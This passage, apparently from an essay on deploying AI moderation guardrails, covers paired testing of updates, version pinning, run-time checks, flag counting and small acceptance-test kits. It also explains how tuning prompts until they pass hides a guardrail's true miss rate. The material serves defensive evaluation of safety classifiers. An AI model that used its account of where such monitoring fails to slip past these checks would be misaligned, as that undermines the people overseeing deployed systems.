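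Finding out whether the update made the guardrail worse takes more texts, but testing both versions on the same texts helps. Suppose Sieve misses 24 of 400 disallowed texts before an update and 36 of 400 afterwards. If each version was tested on a different set of texts, the difference could easily be due to chance. Now suppose both were tested on the same texts, and the new version misses 20 that the old one caught and catches 8 that the old one missed. A split that uneven would happen by chance about 4% of the time, so the tutor company would have good reason to look into the 20 new misses.

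### Version numbers and retirement dates

Suppliers differ in how much control they give customers over updates. AWS applies them automatically, whereas OpenAI's earlier text-only moderation service let customers choose between two settings. Customers on "latest" got each new model whenever OpenAI upgraded, while those on "stable" got advance notice. Notice is useful only if customers can test the new version before it replaces the old one, so a supplier should ideally keep both versions available for a few months.

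Vendors also shut down hosted services. Microsoft stopped developing its older Azure Content Moderator in February 2024 and set its retirement for early 2027, directing customers to Azure AI Content Safety. Three years is a generous amount of time to switch, but customers still have to treat the replacement as a new component, with its own categories and thresholds.

An integrator that downloads a model can keep using the same file indefinitely, which is called pinning a version. Pinning keeps the old test results relevant as long as the rest of the product also stays the same, but it preserves every known weakness too. After the Florida crash, Tesla sent its whole fleet an update that shortened the time drivers could go without touching the wheel. After three warnings, the updated software also disabled automatic steering for an hour or until the driver restarted the car. Pinning the old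 version would have kept its test results relevant but left cars without these safeguards.

The FAA's rule that a changed component needs a new acceptance has a similar drawback. Attackers probe guardrails daily, so a pinned version should probably have an expiry date. An integrator could, for example, pin a version for six months and use that time to test its successor.

### Checks that don't depend on a careful reader

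A supplier can rely less on the integrator by having software enforce parts of the manual. In comments on US policy for automated vehicles, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety argued that driving systems should enforce their own limits instead of relying on users. A guardrail could do the same by checking some of its assumptions every time it runs.

*Persona Guardrail* describes a system that already checks length at run time. It rejects requests that are too long for the model before processing them, mainly to protect speed and computing capacity. Sieve could also run a language detector and return "no verdict" for texts that aren't in English. But it can't tell whether a writer is an adult or whether a history teacher has a legitimate need for violent content. Run-time checks therefore suit conditions about format much better than those about people and purposes.

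Each check adds false alarms, so product makers may be tempted to switch it off, as Uber did with Volvo's automatic emergency braking. The guardrail should at least record that a check has been switched off.

Counting flags is another easy check, but it can miss even a large rise in the guardrail's miss rate when harmful messages are rare. In the earlier homework app example, with 100,000 messages a month, the guardrail produces 2,088 flags, or about 70 a day. If it starts returning "safe" every time, someone will notice within a day. But if its miss rate rises from 10% to 50%, the monthly total falls only to 2,048, a smaller difference than chance often produces. In the chat service, where harmful messages are common, the same rise cuts the total from 6,400 to 4,400. The homework app, where threats are rarest, would therefore need planted test messages to detect the problem.

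The supplier can provide such messages as a small acceptance test that the integrator runs before launch and after each change. A test that has 50 disallowed texts and allows up to six misses would catch the worst mistakes. If its texts were about as difficult as those in *Persona Guardrail*, the blocklist configuration would miss about 24 and practically always fail. The baseline would fail about 98% of the time, and the iterated version would nearly always pass. The test takes minutes and doesn't require collecting users' messages, though it can't show how well the guardrail handles their slang.

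Integrators who adjust a guardrail until it passes can underestimate how many attacks it misses. Suppose a company tries 20 sets of instructions for a general model that it uses as a guardrail. All 20 have a true miss rate of 5%, and the company tests each on 100 attacks. If the results were independent, there would be a better than even chance that at least one set missed no more than one attack. The company would pick that set and believe its miss rate was about 1%.

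*Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) offers a more disciplined procedure. The user sets a maximum miss rate, and the method searches for instructions that stay below that rate while letting through as many harmless messages as possible. It also provides a certificate based on a limited number of test examples. A supplier could include a tool like this in its kit to give an integrator with no statistician a usable limit. The integrator would have to repeat the procedure when attackers change their methods.

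### What this costs small firms and open-source suppliers

A small tutoring company might need a few days to set up a process for pinning a version, running a 50-text kit and counting flags. Building its own test set would occupy one person for over half a year, based on the earlier estimate of more than 1,100 hours to find 400 disallowed messages. Once the set exists, repeating the test after an update takes very little time, so most of the work comes before launch.

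A hosted supplier can require some of this work. For example, it could keep an account in test mode until the integrator passes the kit, and require a new pass after each major update. Small customers might find this annoying, but it would be far less work than writing a safety case.

The maker of an open model can't require anything of its users and usually doesn't know who they are. *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues, 2026) lists "undeclared consumers" among the hidden liabilities of AI systems. These are other systems that use a model's output without its owner's knowledge. When a supplier finds a dangerous fault, it can't individually warn users it doesn't know about.

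A public problem register would remove the need for a list of users like the one the FAA expects suppliers to keep. Each entry would give the hash of the affected model file, the conditions in which the model fails and any known remedy. The integrator's software could look up the hash of its model file every time it starts, much as programmers' tools already check components against vulnerability databases. For a fine-tuned copy, the software would also need the hash of the original model file.

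Somebody would have to pay people to check reports, remove private messages from them, and describe faults without showing attackers how to exploit them. A volunteer project can't reasonably do this alone, so the money would probably have to come from the companies that build commercial products on free guardrails, or from their insurers. Some product makers already record users' complaints and model failures in internal databases, which could supply the first reports if the companies' lawyers allowed it.
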